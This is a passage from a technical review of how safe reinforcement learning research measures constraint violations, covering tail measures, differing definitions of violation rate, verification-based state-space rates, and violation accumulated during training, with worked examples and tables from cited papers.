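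A rise in the mean excess per violating episode can therefore be a good sign, and the mean excess over all episodes helps to show whether it is. In Ant, switching on A-Lag's correction lowered the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4%, while the mean excess per violating episode rose from about 7 to about 12. If the correction had only removed small violations, the mean excess over all episodes would have fallen. It rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so some episodes must have had larger excesses with the correction on.

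Readers also need to know which number a paper divided by. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies with a penalty on cost and adjusts that penalty with ADRC, a technique from control engineering. It defines "violation magnitude" as the average amount by which violating episodes exceed the cost limit of 25. The paper's results don't fit that definition. If a share p of episodes is over the limit by m on average, and every other episode costs at most 25, the mean cost can be at most 25 + p × m. For one method on a racing-car task, the paper reports p = 71.44% and m = 18.47, which gives a maximum of 38.2, but the reported mean cost is 40.76. The variation between the five seeds is too small to explain the difference. The numbers do fit if m is an average over all episodes, which would make it the mean of the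 excesses.

The difference can change which method looks safer. On a swimming-robot task, Zhang and colleagues report that one algorithm had a violation rate of 11.3% and a magnitude of 2.44 with ADRC, and a rate of 35.4% and a magnitude of 1.78 with an older controller. Under the definition as written, the mean excesses are 0.28 with ADRC and 0.63 with the older controller, so ADRC is better. If the magnitudes are already averages over all episodes, the means are 2.44 and 1.78, and ADRC is worse. Some rows also appear in two of their tables under different task and method names, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

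### The worst tenth

The mean of the worst episodes depends only on the episodes with the highest total costs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) estimate it by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest total costs. They call a policy *tail-safe* if this average is within the limit. A tail-safe policy can still have single episodes over the limit, because the limit applies only to the average of the ten.

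They tested five standard algorithms, all designed to limit expected cost, on PointGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards. The limit was 25, and each row averages three or four training runs:

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
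| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only one of the five algorithms with a mean cost within the limit, but it ranks fourth when they are compared on their worst tenth of episodes. That tenth contributes 13.9 of CPO's mean cost of 19, and its other episodes average about 6. CPO also earned very little reward, so it lost most of its task performance without avoiding high-cost episodes. None of the algorithms was tail-safe on this task or on the two harder ones.

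Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst tenth within the limit using four kinds of stricter constraint, some of them aimed directly at the tail. None of the settings they measured on PointGoal1 succeeded. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the worst-tenth mean stayed above about 130. But on simulated running tasks, several methods became tail-safe without losing most of their return. They suggest this is because safe episodes with a high return were common in the running tasks and rare in navigation. A bad worst-tenth figure may therefore reflect the task as much as the algorithm.

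If the worst-tenth mean is within the limit, at most a tenth of episodes are over the limit, because otherwise all of the worst tenth would be over it and so would their average. The reverse isn't always true, since only a tenth of policy B's episodes are over 5 but their average is 40. This is why *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CVaR as a conservative stand-in for a limit on the probability of exceeding a total.

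The mean of the excesses also caps the worst-share mean. Writing q for the share of worst episodes, the formula for CVaR given earlier implies:

mean of the worst share q ≤ d + (mean of the excesses) / q

For policy B the right-hand side is 5 + 3.5/0.1 = 40, which equals its worst-tenth mean. A reader who has only the mean of the excesses can therefore still put an upper limit on the worst-tenth mean.

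Two CVaR figures are comparable only if they use the same share of episodes. Policy B has a mean of 8 over its worst half, 16 over its worst quarter and 40 over its worst tenth. Tetteh and Fleming report the worst tenth, and note that the developers of ORAC, an earlier method, reported the worst half and the worst quarter. The figure also depends on how training runs are combined. Tetteh and Fleming compute it for each run and then average the results, which describes a typical policy. Pooling the episodes from all the runs instead would give a figure at least as high, because the worst tenth could then come mainly from the worst run.

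A policy trained to limit CVaR may still have a bad tail in testing, because training often uses a prediction of discounted future cost from a given state and action, whereas the test uses the undiscounted totals of complete episodes. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) adds that training signals based on sampled CVaR can be noisy when the worst share is small. It instead penalizes actions on which several cost predictions disagree, and states that this penalty is neither a probability of a costly episode nor a guaranteed bound. CVaR estimates in testing can also be noisy, since the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode.

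### Different meanings of "violation rate"

The episode violation rate is always a percentage of episodes, but papers differ on which episodes to count and what makes one a violation, so their rates can be hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that a policy violates a constraint in an episode. Its constraints are limits on things such as a robot's position or a car's speed, so one step outside a limit makes the whole episode a violation. The paper reports this rate alongside the reward the agent collects before its first violation.

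Three papers from 2026 use the same name for other quantities or other sets of episodes. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains teams of simulated robots to avoid collisions and also counts any unsafe step. Zhang et al. and Kwon et al. count only episodes whose total exceeds a limit.

| Paper | Episodes counted | What makes an episode a violation |
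|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 100 test episodes | a penalty above zero at any step |
| Zhang and colleagues | all episodes during training | total cost over 25 |
| Kwon and colleagues | all test episodes, including those in which the policy is still adapting | total cost over a budget drawn at random for each run of episodes |

An agent that takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode has a violation rate of 100% if the rate counts episodes with any unsafe step, but 0% if it counts only episodes whose total cost exceeds a limit that allows one such step. For one policy on one task, with costs that are never negative, the share of episodes over a limit can't be higher than the share with any unsafe step. A low any-step rate guarantees a low over-limit rate, but neither rate can be calculated from the other.

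Even papers that judge episodes by their total cost can differ on whether an episode exactly at the limit counts as a violation. Zhang and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues count an episode only if its total cost exceeds the limit, whereas Ray and colleagues use "at least" in their example of a chance constraint. When costs are whole numbers and policies are trained to use most of the allowed cost, this difference could affect a fair number of episodes.

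The set of episodes matters just as much. A rate over all of training can be lower than the final policy's rate, even though it includes early policies that nobody would deploy. For the swimming robot, one ADRC method exceeded the limit in 14.2% of episodes at the end of training, but in 7.0% according to a second table, which apparently covers training as a whole.

In that final test, the mean cost was also a poor guide to the violation rate. All four trained policies had a mean cost under 25, but 12% to 38% of their episodes exceeded 25, depending on the policy. The policy with the lowest mean cost (16.8) had a violation rate of 14.2%, while another with a mean of 19.0 had a lower rate of 12.2%.

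In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the result depends on how long the policy has to adapt. A-Lag's violation rate dropped after the first episode in every task. The first episode is one of ten for the running robots and one of fifty in a grid-world task, so a longer test would probably give a lower rate for the same policy. The result also depends on the random budgets, and a rate averaged over generous and tight budgets is a poor guide to how the policy would do with a budget of 25.

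For these reasons, a figure of 15% in one of these papers can't be compared with 15% in another. Publishing the total cost of every test episode would solve much of the problem. If costs are never negative, an episode contains an unsafe step exactly when its total is above zero, so a reader can compute every measure in this section from these totals, for any limit.

### Which measure fits which constraint

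A measure used to check whether a policy meets its constraint should have the same form as the constraint. Mean cost suits a limit on expected total cost. The violation rate suits a chance constraint if both define a violation the same way, and CVaR suits a limit on the worst outcomes if both cover the same share of episodes. If the constraint must hold in every episode, the violation rate must be zero.

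The mean of the excesses is the natural measure if the designer limits the expected excess, but it doesn't directly test any of the constraints above. Limiting the expected excess makes sense when going over by 20 is about twice as bad as going over by 10 and staying under earns no credit. The mean excess among violating episodes doesn't work as a constraint, because a policy could meet it by adding small violations. It is best reported next to the violation rate, where it helps explain why two policies with the same rate differ.

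## Measuring violation over the state space

Test episodes show how a policy behaves only in the states it reaches. If nobody steps out of a side door during a hundred trips, the hospital robot's test record doesn't show what it would do if someone did. Instead of running episodes, a tester can choose a region of states, specify which actions are unsafe there, and compute the share of the region in which the policy would choose one of them. That share is the *state-space violation rate*. Papers often call it the "violation rate", but it measures something very different from the episode violation rate, which is a share of test runs.

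The method suits neural network policies. The network takes the state as a list of numbers and calculates a score for each action, and the policy usually takes the highest-scoring action. Because the network is a known formula, a program can calculate its scores for a whole range of states at once.

### From a safety property to a percentage

The tester first writes a safety *property*, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the network's output. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) used this property for a wheeled robot: if one obstacle is too close on the left and another is in front, the robot must turn right, wherever the target is. The region is a box, meaning a range for each input. Here the left and front distance readings have low ranges, and the target's position can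 take any value.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the rate as:

violation rate = |{x : P(x) and Q(N(x))}| / |{x : P(x)}|

P(x) means that input x is in the region, N(x) is the network's output for x, and Q means that this output is unsafe. The bars stand for the number of inputs on a very fine grid or, for continuous inputs, their volume.

Next, a verification program passes the box through the network layer by layer. If an input lies between 0 and 1 and the network multiplies it by 3, the result lies between 0 and 3. Repeating this for every operation gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each action. If the unsafe action's highest score is below another action's lowest, the whole box is safe. If the unsafe action's lowest score is above every other action's highest, the whole box is unsafe. Otherwise, the program splits the box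 and checks each part the same way.

Suppose the hospital robot must not drive forward when a person is less than 1 m ahead. Its network has one input, the distance x in metres. It gives "forward" a score of x and "stop" a score of 4 − 4x, so the robot wrongly drives forward whenever the person is more than 0.8 m away. The true violation rate is 20%, and the program approaches it like this:

| Distance (m) | Forward score | Stop score | Result |
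|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 | undecided, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 4 | safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 2 | undecided, split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 2 | safe |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 1 | undecided, split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.5 to 1 | undecided |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0.875 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | unsafe |

After three splits, 12.5% of the region is known to be unsafe and another 12.5% is undecided, so the violation rate is between 12.5% and 25%. A fourth split narrows this to between 18.75% and 25%. The program stops when the undecided boxes are small enough, and a cautious tester counts those boxes as unsafe.

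Real networks need far more splits, because the possible error in the scores builds up from layer to layer. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli give an example in which a network's output varied by about 0.0091 over a region, but the verification program Neurify could only establish a range of 11, more than a thousand times too wide. Smaller boxes give tighter ranges, but their number grows quickly. Halving each input range once for a robot with 17 inputs produces 131,072 boxes.

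### Counting unsafe inputs

Ordinary verification determines only whether a region contains any unsafe input, so it can't distinguish a policy that is unsafe on 90% of the region from one that is unsafe on a millionth of it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues therefore study the problem of counting unsafe inputs.

The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains both, the method halves it. Otherwise the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe and needs no further splitting. In the paper's small example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, each in steps of 0.01, which gives 10,201 possible inputs. The method finds that 8,951 of them are unsafe, a rate of 87.7%.

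Answering even one of these questions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues prove that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof matches each solution of a formula with exactly one unsafe input, so any fast method for counting unsafe inputs would also count solutions quickly. In practice, exact counting becomes infeasible even for moderately large networks.

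They also propose an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples some unsafe inputs and cuts the region at their median, so that each side should contain about half of the unsafe volume. Then it keeps one side at random and repeats until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. Suppose that after three cuts the box makes up 10% of the region and 40% of the box is unsafe. That unsafe part is 4% of the region, and doubling it once per cut gives an estimate of 4% × 2³ = 32% for the whole region.

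This estimate is right on average even if the cuts are uneven, because the method keeps each side with probability one half and then doubles the result. A nonnegative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 1/2^β, so CountingProVe divides its estimate by 2^β, repeats the procedure t times and returns the smallest value. The probability that this value exceeds the true rate is at most 1/2^(βt), which is less than one in a thousand for β = 1 and t = 10.

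The result is a lower bound, which can show that a policy is unsafe but not that it is safe. For an upper bound, the tester can apply the procedure to the safe inputs and subtract the result from 100%. Corsi, Amir and colleagues found in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that CountingProVe gives poor estimates when the true rate is about 1% or less. Many well-trained policies are in that range, so the researchers rechecked such cases with an exact tool.

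### Sampling, and its use in training

Sampling methods are orders of magnitude faster than exact counting and only slightly less precise, according to *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023). Their results hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. If 919 random inputs from a box are all safe, a tester can be 99% confident that at most 0.5% of the box is unsafe, because if more were unsafe, the probability of drawing 919 safe inputs would be less than 0.995⁹¹⁹, or about 1%. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) extends this kind of guarantee to a whole list of boxes, with more samples per box as the list grows.

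Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, use sampling during training, when formal verification would be too slow. A yes-or-no cost gives the agent no warning until it has actually done something unsafe. They replace it with a penalty that depends on what the policy would do in similar states:

1. When the agent is in a state covered by one or more properties, the program samples m states from each property's region.
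2. It runs the network on each sample and checks whether the unsafe action has the highest score.
3. It subtracts the share of samples with an unsafe choice from the reward.

This takes no extra steps in the environment. If the agent does something unsafe that no property covers, the program creates a new property from a small box around that state and the action the agent took. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write the other properties by hand, which is difficult when nobody knows how the robot will respond to its controls. They check the finished policies with formal verification, which is sensible because the training penalty is only an estimate.

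### Results for surgical and navigation robots

An early use of the measure was in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), where Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained policies to move a simulated surgical arm to a kidney and lift the fat covering a tumour. Eleven properties required the arm to stay within a safe workspace while approaching and lifting the tissue. A policy penalised in training for leaving the workspace or touching an organ had a mean violation rate of 3.07%, compared with 27.02% for a policy trained without the penalty. The two policies exposed almost the same share of the tumour, so the penalty did not noticeably affect task performance.

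The means hide large differences between properties. The third policy in this table trained on only the first few of them:

| Property | All properties | No properties | First few only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, side nearest the spine | 24.4% | 91.4% | 0% |
| Approach, lower z limit | 9.4% | 61.5% | 0% |
| Approach, upper z limit | 0% | 29.8% | 100% |
| Lifting, lower y limit | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |
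| Mean of all 11 | 3.07% | 27.02% | 14.52% |

The policy with the lowest mean violation rate was unsafe on almost a quarter of the region for the spine property, but its rate was zero for nine of the other properties. The policy trained on a few properties was much worse on average but had a rate of zero near the spine. A surgeon might well prefer the second policy if hitting the spine were the main danger. Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the properties because some matter more than others. If the spine property had half the total weight, the first policy's mean would be 12.7%.

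*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025) used a similar measure to test a training method called ε-retrain. Whenever the agent incurs a cost, ε-retrain draws a small box around the previous state and merges it with any similar box. It starts some later episodes inside these boxes, so the agent gets more practice where it went wrong. The share of such episodes falls as training goes on.

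For a robot that navigates without a map, they chose three of these boxes and computed the share of each in which the final policies would collide. These are averages over the training runs, first without ε-retrain and then with it:

| Algorithm | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
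| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

The rate was lower with ε-retrain in 10 of 12 comparisons. The improvement is clear for the two PPO algorithms but small or mixed for TRPO. The test favours ε-retrain because the boxes come from its own training runs, where its agents could practise in them. Independently chosen boxes would test more fairly whether the policies are safer in general.

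### Volume and visits

The main weakness of the state-space violation rate is that it gives every part of the region equal weight, however often the policy goes there. Suppose all of the hospital robot's steps fall within the region and two policies have these results:

| Measure | Policy M | Policy N | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of the region | 3% | 27% | M |
| Share of steps spent in the unsafe part | 20% | 0.1% | N |
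| Unsafe steps per 1,000 | 200 | 1 | N |

Policy M violates the constraints in one-ninth as much of the state space as policy N, but its violation score is 200 times higher than N's when states are weighted by how often each policy visits them. This could happen if M violates the constraints only in the pharmacy doorway, which is a tiny part of the building but on every route, while N violates them in rooms it almost never enters. Weighting by visits gives the share of time the policy is unsafe in ordinary test episodes, so the result again depends on which episodes the tester ran.

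Papers disagree about what the volume figure means. Pore and colleagues call it an upper bound on the probability of violating a property, but this isn't true in general. Policy M is a counterexample, because its probability of violation is 20% and its volume figure is only 3%. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli say the figure is not the true probability of a violation during a task, because some states are more likely than others. It is a probability only if every input in the region is equally likely.

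Some of the volume may consist of inputs that can never occur. Pore and colleagues' network receives the arm's position, the target's position and the distance between them, which is determined by the two positions. In one analysis they varied the distance and one coordinate of the arm independently, so some of the combinations were geometrically impossible. When they recorded 1,000 ordinary episodes, the policy trained with all the properties rarely reached the states in which it would violate one.

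Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured both kinds of rate on the same policies. In a simple grid world, 25 trained agents had no collisions in 500 test episodes each, or about 120,000 actions per agent. But verification showed that they would move unsafely on 0.05% to 0.09% of the inputs covered by the properties. If only a tenth of an agent's actions had been on inputs drawn uniformly from that region, a rate of 0.05% would have caused about six collisions. The agents evidently encountered unsafe inputs much less often than those inputs' share of the region suggests.

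These inputs matter even if they are rarely visited, because visit frequencies can change after deployment. The hospital may rearrange a ward, a sensor may drift, or someone may deliberately interfere with the robot. If policy N went from spending 0.1% of its steps in its unsafe region to 10%, it would take 100 times as many unsafe steps without any change to the network. Pore and colleagues make a similar point about surgery, where a rare state can still be fatal.

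Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested what happens when a policy starts near its unsafe inputs. For five policies that steer a wheeled robot, 0.8% to 2.8% of the region was unsafe. The policies collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary episodes, but in 17% to 23% of episodes that started near their unsafe inputs, which ordinary testing had mostly missed. Each policy had its own weaknesses. When four of the policies started near the unsafe inputs of the fifth, they collided in only 1% to 3% of episodes.

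These results are a good reason to look for rarely visited unsafe states, but they don't justify giving equal weight to equal volumes. Even in a new ward, some states will be more likely than others. The volume also depends on how the engineer encodes the inputs. In the one-input example, the robot drove forward when the person was between 0.8 and 1 m away, which is 20% of the region. If the network received the squared distance instead, the unsafe range would be 0.64 to 1, or 36%, although the robot would behave the same way. Doubling the region by adding states in which the policy is always safe would halve the violation rate.

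The tester can still use volume to calculate a worst case by assuming a limit on how unevenly the robot will visit the region. If no part of the region receives a share of the steps more than κ times its share of the volume, the unsafe share of steps is at most κ times the unsafe share of volume. For κ = 2, that is 6% for a policy like M and 54% for one like N. Policy M's actual visits violate the assumption for κ = 2, because the unsafe 3% of the volume receives 20% of the steps, almost seven times its share.

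A rate of exactly zero avoids the weighting problem, because the policy makes no unsafe choice anywhere in the region, however often it visits each part. But the guarantee covers only what the properties describe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues could write properties that covered every possible collision in their grid world, but not for the wheeled robot. Each property also concerns a single decision, so a policy may satisfy all of them and still get into a position from which it can't avoid a collision several steps later. A policy can also get a low rate by doing very little. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli found that their agents scored as very safe early in training, when they mostly stayed still or close to where they started.

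## Measuring violation accumulated during training

A policy can stay within its limit in every test after violating it many times during training. An agent that knows nothing about a hospital ward will get too close to people before it learns not to. This harms nobody in a simulator, but it puts patients at risk if the agent trains in a real corridor. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate. A training record from a simulator can also help predict violations after deployment if the hospital plans to let the same algorithm keep learning.

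### Why training overshoots the limit

Many constrained algorithms are Lagrangian methods, which subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a penalty weight λ. After each round of training they adjust the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (mean cost − d))

Here d is the limit and η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01, λ starts at zero and the first policies have a mean cost of 75. At that cost, each round adds 0.5 to λ, and the agent keeps violating the limit until the penalty outweighs the reward for doing so. λ starts to fall only once the mean cost is below 25, so the policy may become overcautious. At a mean cost of 5, λ falls by 0.2 per round. Once λ has fallen far enough, the cost rises again. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes oscillating costs and long violations to this delay in adjusting λ.

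Final test results don't show how much an algorithm violated its constraints during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared the training records of four constrained algorithms on the CRAX benchmark. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four algorithms ended training within their cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier.

### Cost rate

Some early papers compared plots of cost during training by eye, and others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues proposed the *cost rate* for their Safety Gym benchmark:

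cost rate = total cost during training / total number of training steps

If every cost is 0 or 1, the cost rate is the share of training steps that were unsafe. A run with 50,000 unsafe steps out of a million has a cost rate of 0.05. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode. With 1,000 steps per episode, this run averaged a cost of 50 per episode, which is twice the limit if the limit is 25.

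Ray and colleagues want the measure to include everything the agent did in training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. This matters because agents often take random actions during training that they don't take in tests.

They prefer the cost rate to the alternatives because it relates directly to safety, since a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. They also argue that it is easier to interpret than total cost and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They concede that these comparisons are imperfect, because a very long run can average away a bad start. If the run above continued for another nine million steps without an unsafe one, its cost rate would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, although the same 50,000 unsafe steps had happened. Total cost is the better measure of the harm actually done.

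Their most debatable choice is to include costs below the limit. They argue that equal sums of costs usually carry equal risk, so a measure should count all costs, not only the excess. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, a run that averages 24 and a run that averages 2 both have an excess of zero, but the first has 12 times as many unsafe steps. The difference matters if each unsafe step is a near miss with a patient.

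But Ray and colleagues also say in the same paper that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. They say the limit represents this point. If so, costs below the limit shouldn't count. The cost rate is therefore the better measure when an engineer chose the limit as a compromise between safety and performance, and the excess over the limit is better when costs below it do no harm.

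Ray and colleagues also admit that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the unstable run is clearly worse.

In their experiments on 18 tasks, ranking algorithms by cost rate gave a slightly different order from ranking them by the final policies' excess cost. They divided each figure by the result for PPO, an algorithm that ignores costs. PPO-Lagrangian had a relative cost rate of 0.245 and a relative final excess of 0.026, while TRPO-Lagrangian had 0.265 and 0.018. PPO-Lagrangian was therefore slightly safer during training and TRPO-Lagrangian slightly safer at the end, but differences this small are weak evidence with three seeds per task.

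### Cumulative excess

Tomilin and colleagues count only the excess. Their *cumulative violation* is:

CumViol = (1 / (d × length of training)) × ∫ max(0, Ĉ(t) − d) dt

Ĉ(t) is the episode cost measured by evaluating the policy after t training steps. The integral is an integrated excess, like the one for blood lactate, but over training. Dividing by the length of training gives the average excess, and dividing by d expresses it as a fraction of the limit. With a limit of 25, a value of 0.5 means the excess averaged 12.5 over training.

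In this measure, a safe period can't offset an unsafe one. But if each evaluation averages several episodes, low-cost episodes can still offset high-cost ones within that evaluation. The measure also uses costs from evaluations, whereas Ray and colleagues wanted to count costs from all training experience, so it can miss harm that happens only while the agent is exploring.

Tomilin and colleagues report cumulative violation next to *reward efficiency*, the area under the reward curve divided by the length of training and by the best final return among the constrained methods. A high value means an algorithm reached good performance early. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the policy violates the constraint, had the highest mean efficiency, at 0.59. PPO-Lagrangian had 0.51, and PPOPID, a version that adjusts λ more steadily, had 0.48. But P3O also had the highest cumulative violation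 on all but one task, counting two where every algorithm tied at zero. On the humanoid speed task, its cost exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 25 on average.

Fast learning evidently doesn't require the largest cumulative violation. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can change the policy, was the most efficient of the four algorithms on three tasks, and P3O had higher cumulative violation than FOCOPS on all three. P3O's violations therefore may not fully explain why it learned quickly.

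An algorithm can also have a low cumulative violation because it failed to learn. FOCOPS was the only algorithm that never exceeded the limit on the humanoid speed task, but it barely learned to run. PPOPID is a better example of improvement because, with similar efficiency, it violated less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated, even though their final results were close.

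### Violation with and without cancellation

Theoretical papers use a similar sum, which they usually study together with *regret*. An algorithm's regret is the total reward it loses during training compared with always using the best policy that meets the constraints. The corresponding total for safety depends on whether episodes under the limit can cancel episodes over it. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, and K the number of episodes:

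- with cancellation: max(0, Σ (Cₖ − d))
- without cancellation: Σ max(0, Cₖ − d)

Suppose episode costs alternate between 0 and 10 and the limit is 5. The differences from the limit are −5, +5, −5, +5 and so on, so the signed total returns to zero after every second episode. The excesses over the limit are 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, so their sum grows by 2.5 per episode on average and reaches 2,500 after a thousand episodes.

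The table compares this with two other invented training runs. Each has 100 episodes of 100 steps.

| Measure | Steady | Alternating | Bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode costs | always 5 | 0, 10, 0, 10, … | 10 for 50 episodes, then 0 |
| Cost rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Signed total | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of excesses | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| CumViol | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cost rate and the signed total are the same for all three runs. The sum of excesses distinguishes the steady run from the other two, but it can't yet distinguish a run that has learned to be safe from one that never settles. If training continues to 1,000 episodes, the run with the bad start still has a sum of 250, while the alternating run has 2,500.

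The alternating run counts as a violation only because its policy keeps changing. A single policy that incurred either of the two costs with equal probability would satisfy the constraint, as did the hospital robot that took the shortcut at random.

Cancellation can also happen between steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) calls the total violation "soft" if steps can cancel and "hard" if they can't. In its example, the cost minus the threshold is −1 in odd episodes and +1 in even ones. After 100 episodes the soft violation is zero, although half the episodes broke the constraint. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) makes the same distinction and points out that an episode's total can be small despite one very dangerous step if safer steps offset it.

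### What the theoretical bounds guarantee

Bounds on both kinds of total often grow with the square root of the number of episodes, but they guarantee different things. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for two agents that compete for reward while sharing a constraint. Their total lets episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare cancel violations in others, because they add up the signed violations from all episodes before replacing a negative result with zero.

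Suppose the signed total is at most 10√K. After 10,000 episodes it is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per episode, so the average cost over training is at most 0.1 above the limit. If the hospital picked one of the 10,000 training policies at random, the expected cost, averaged over the possible picks, would also be at most 0.1 above the limit, but the policy it actually picked could cost far more. The alternating run satisfies the 10√K bound however long it runs, although every second policy costs twice the limit.

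If the same bound applies without cancellation, the alternating run breaks it after 16 episodes. The bound also allows at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes to exceed the limit by 1 or more, and at most 10,000 of the first million, so the permitted share falls from 10% to 1%. It still doesn't guarantee that the last policy is safe, because the last episode could be one of those that exceed the limit.

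Wei et al. and Xiong et al. both prove square-root bounds on total violation when safe steps can't offset unsafe ones. They also prove lower bounds that grow at the same rate, so no algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate on every problem of this kind. Xiong et al. explain that the total can't be zero because the agent starts out knowing nothing about which states are unsafe. Some earlier papers guaranteed safety throughout training, but they assumed that the agent already knew a safe action for every state or a set of safe moves.

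The bound is better if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, because the agent can then recognise unsafe states quickly. In this case, Xiong and colleagues obtain a bound that does not grow with the length of training, apart from logarithmic factors. States only just over the threshold are difficult to identify from noisy measurements, but each visit to one adds little to the total violation.

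Their algorithm also has to recognise danger in advance. For example, a car may be within every limit but travelling too fast to stop before a wall. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state or to another potentially unsafe one. To find these states, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states it has identified. It then avoids actions that could lead to potentially unsafe states. The violation total includes only the excess in states that are actually unsafe.

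Wei and colleagues link the choice of total to the design of the penalty. In the Lagrangian update above, each safe round lowers λ, which in effect tracks signed violation. Their algorithm adds only the excess to its penalty, so safe behaviour never offsets later violations. It also treats actions as safe until the data suggest otherwise, and explores aggressively at the start to be safer for most of training. This suits a robot that can survive some early mistakes. It would be a poor choice where the first mistake could kill someone, and a square-root bound does not rule out such a mistake.

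### The longest unsafe runs during training

The totals above ignore whether unsafe steps come one at a time or in long runs. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long runs are worse for two reasons. A prolonged violation is more harmful than a few brief ones, and it is less informative, because brief crossings show the agent where the boundary of the unsafe area is. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

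1. Divide training into parts, here three equal ones.
2. For each episode, find the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these values in each *rollout*, the batch of episodes that the agent collects between two updates of its policy.
4. In each part of training, keep only the rollouts with the highest values, such as the worst tenth.
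5. Average the values that remain.

Suppose a rollout has three episodes of 50 steps, with longest unsafe runs of 3, 8 and 0 steps. These runs make up 0.06, 0.16 and 0 of their episodes, so the rollout's value is the largest share, 0.16. If that third of training has 20 rollouts, the worst tenth is two rollouts. If their values are 0.16 and 0.30, the EMCC is the mean, 0.23.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms with three seeds each. They designed a simple task, Circle2D, in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circular forbidden area. The best safe route leads around the edge to a corridor on the far side. They also used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. These results include the main disagreements between EMCC and cost rate:

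| Task and algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Final mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3 (limit 5), CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D level 3, WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D level 3, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| Point robot, circle task (limit 25), TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
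| Point robot, circle task, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182.4 |
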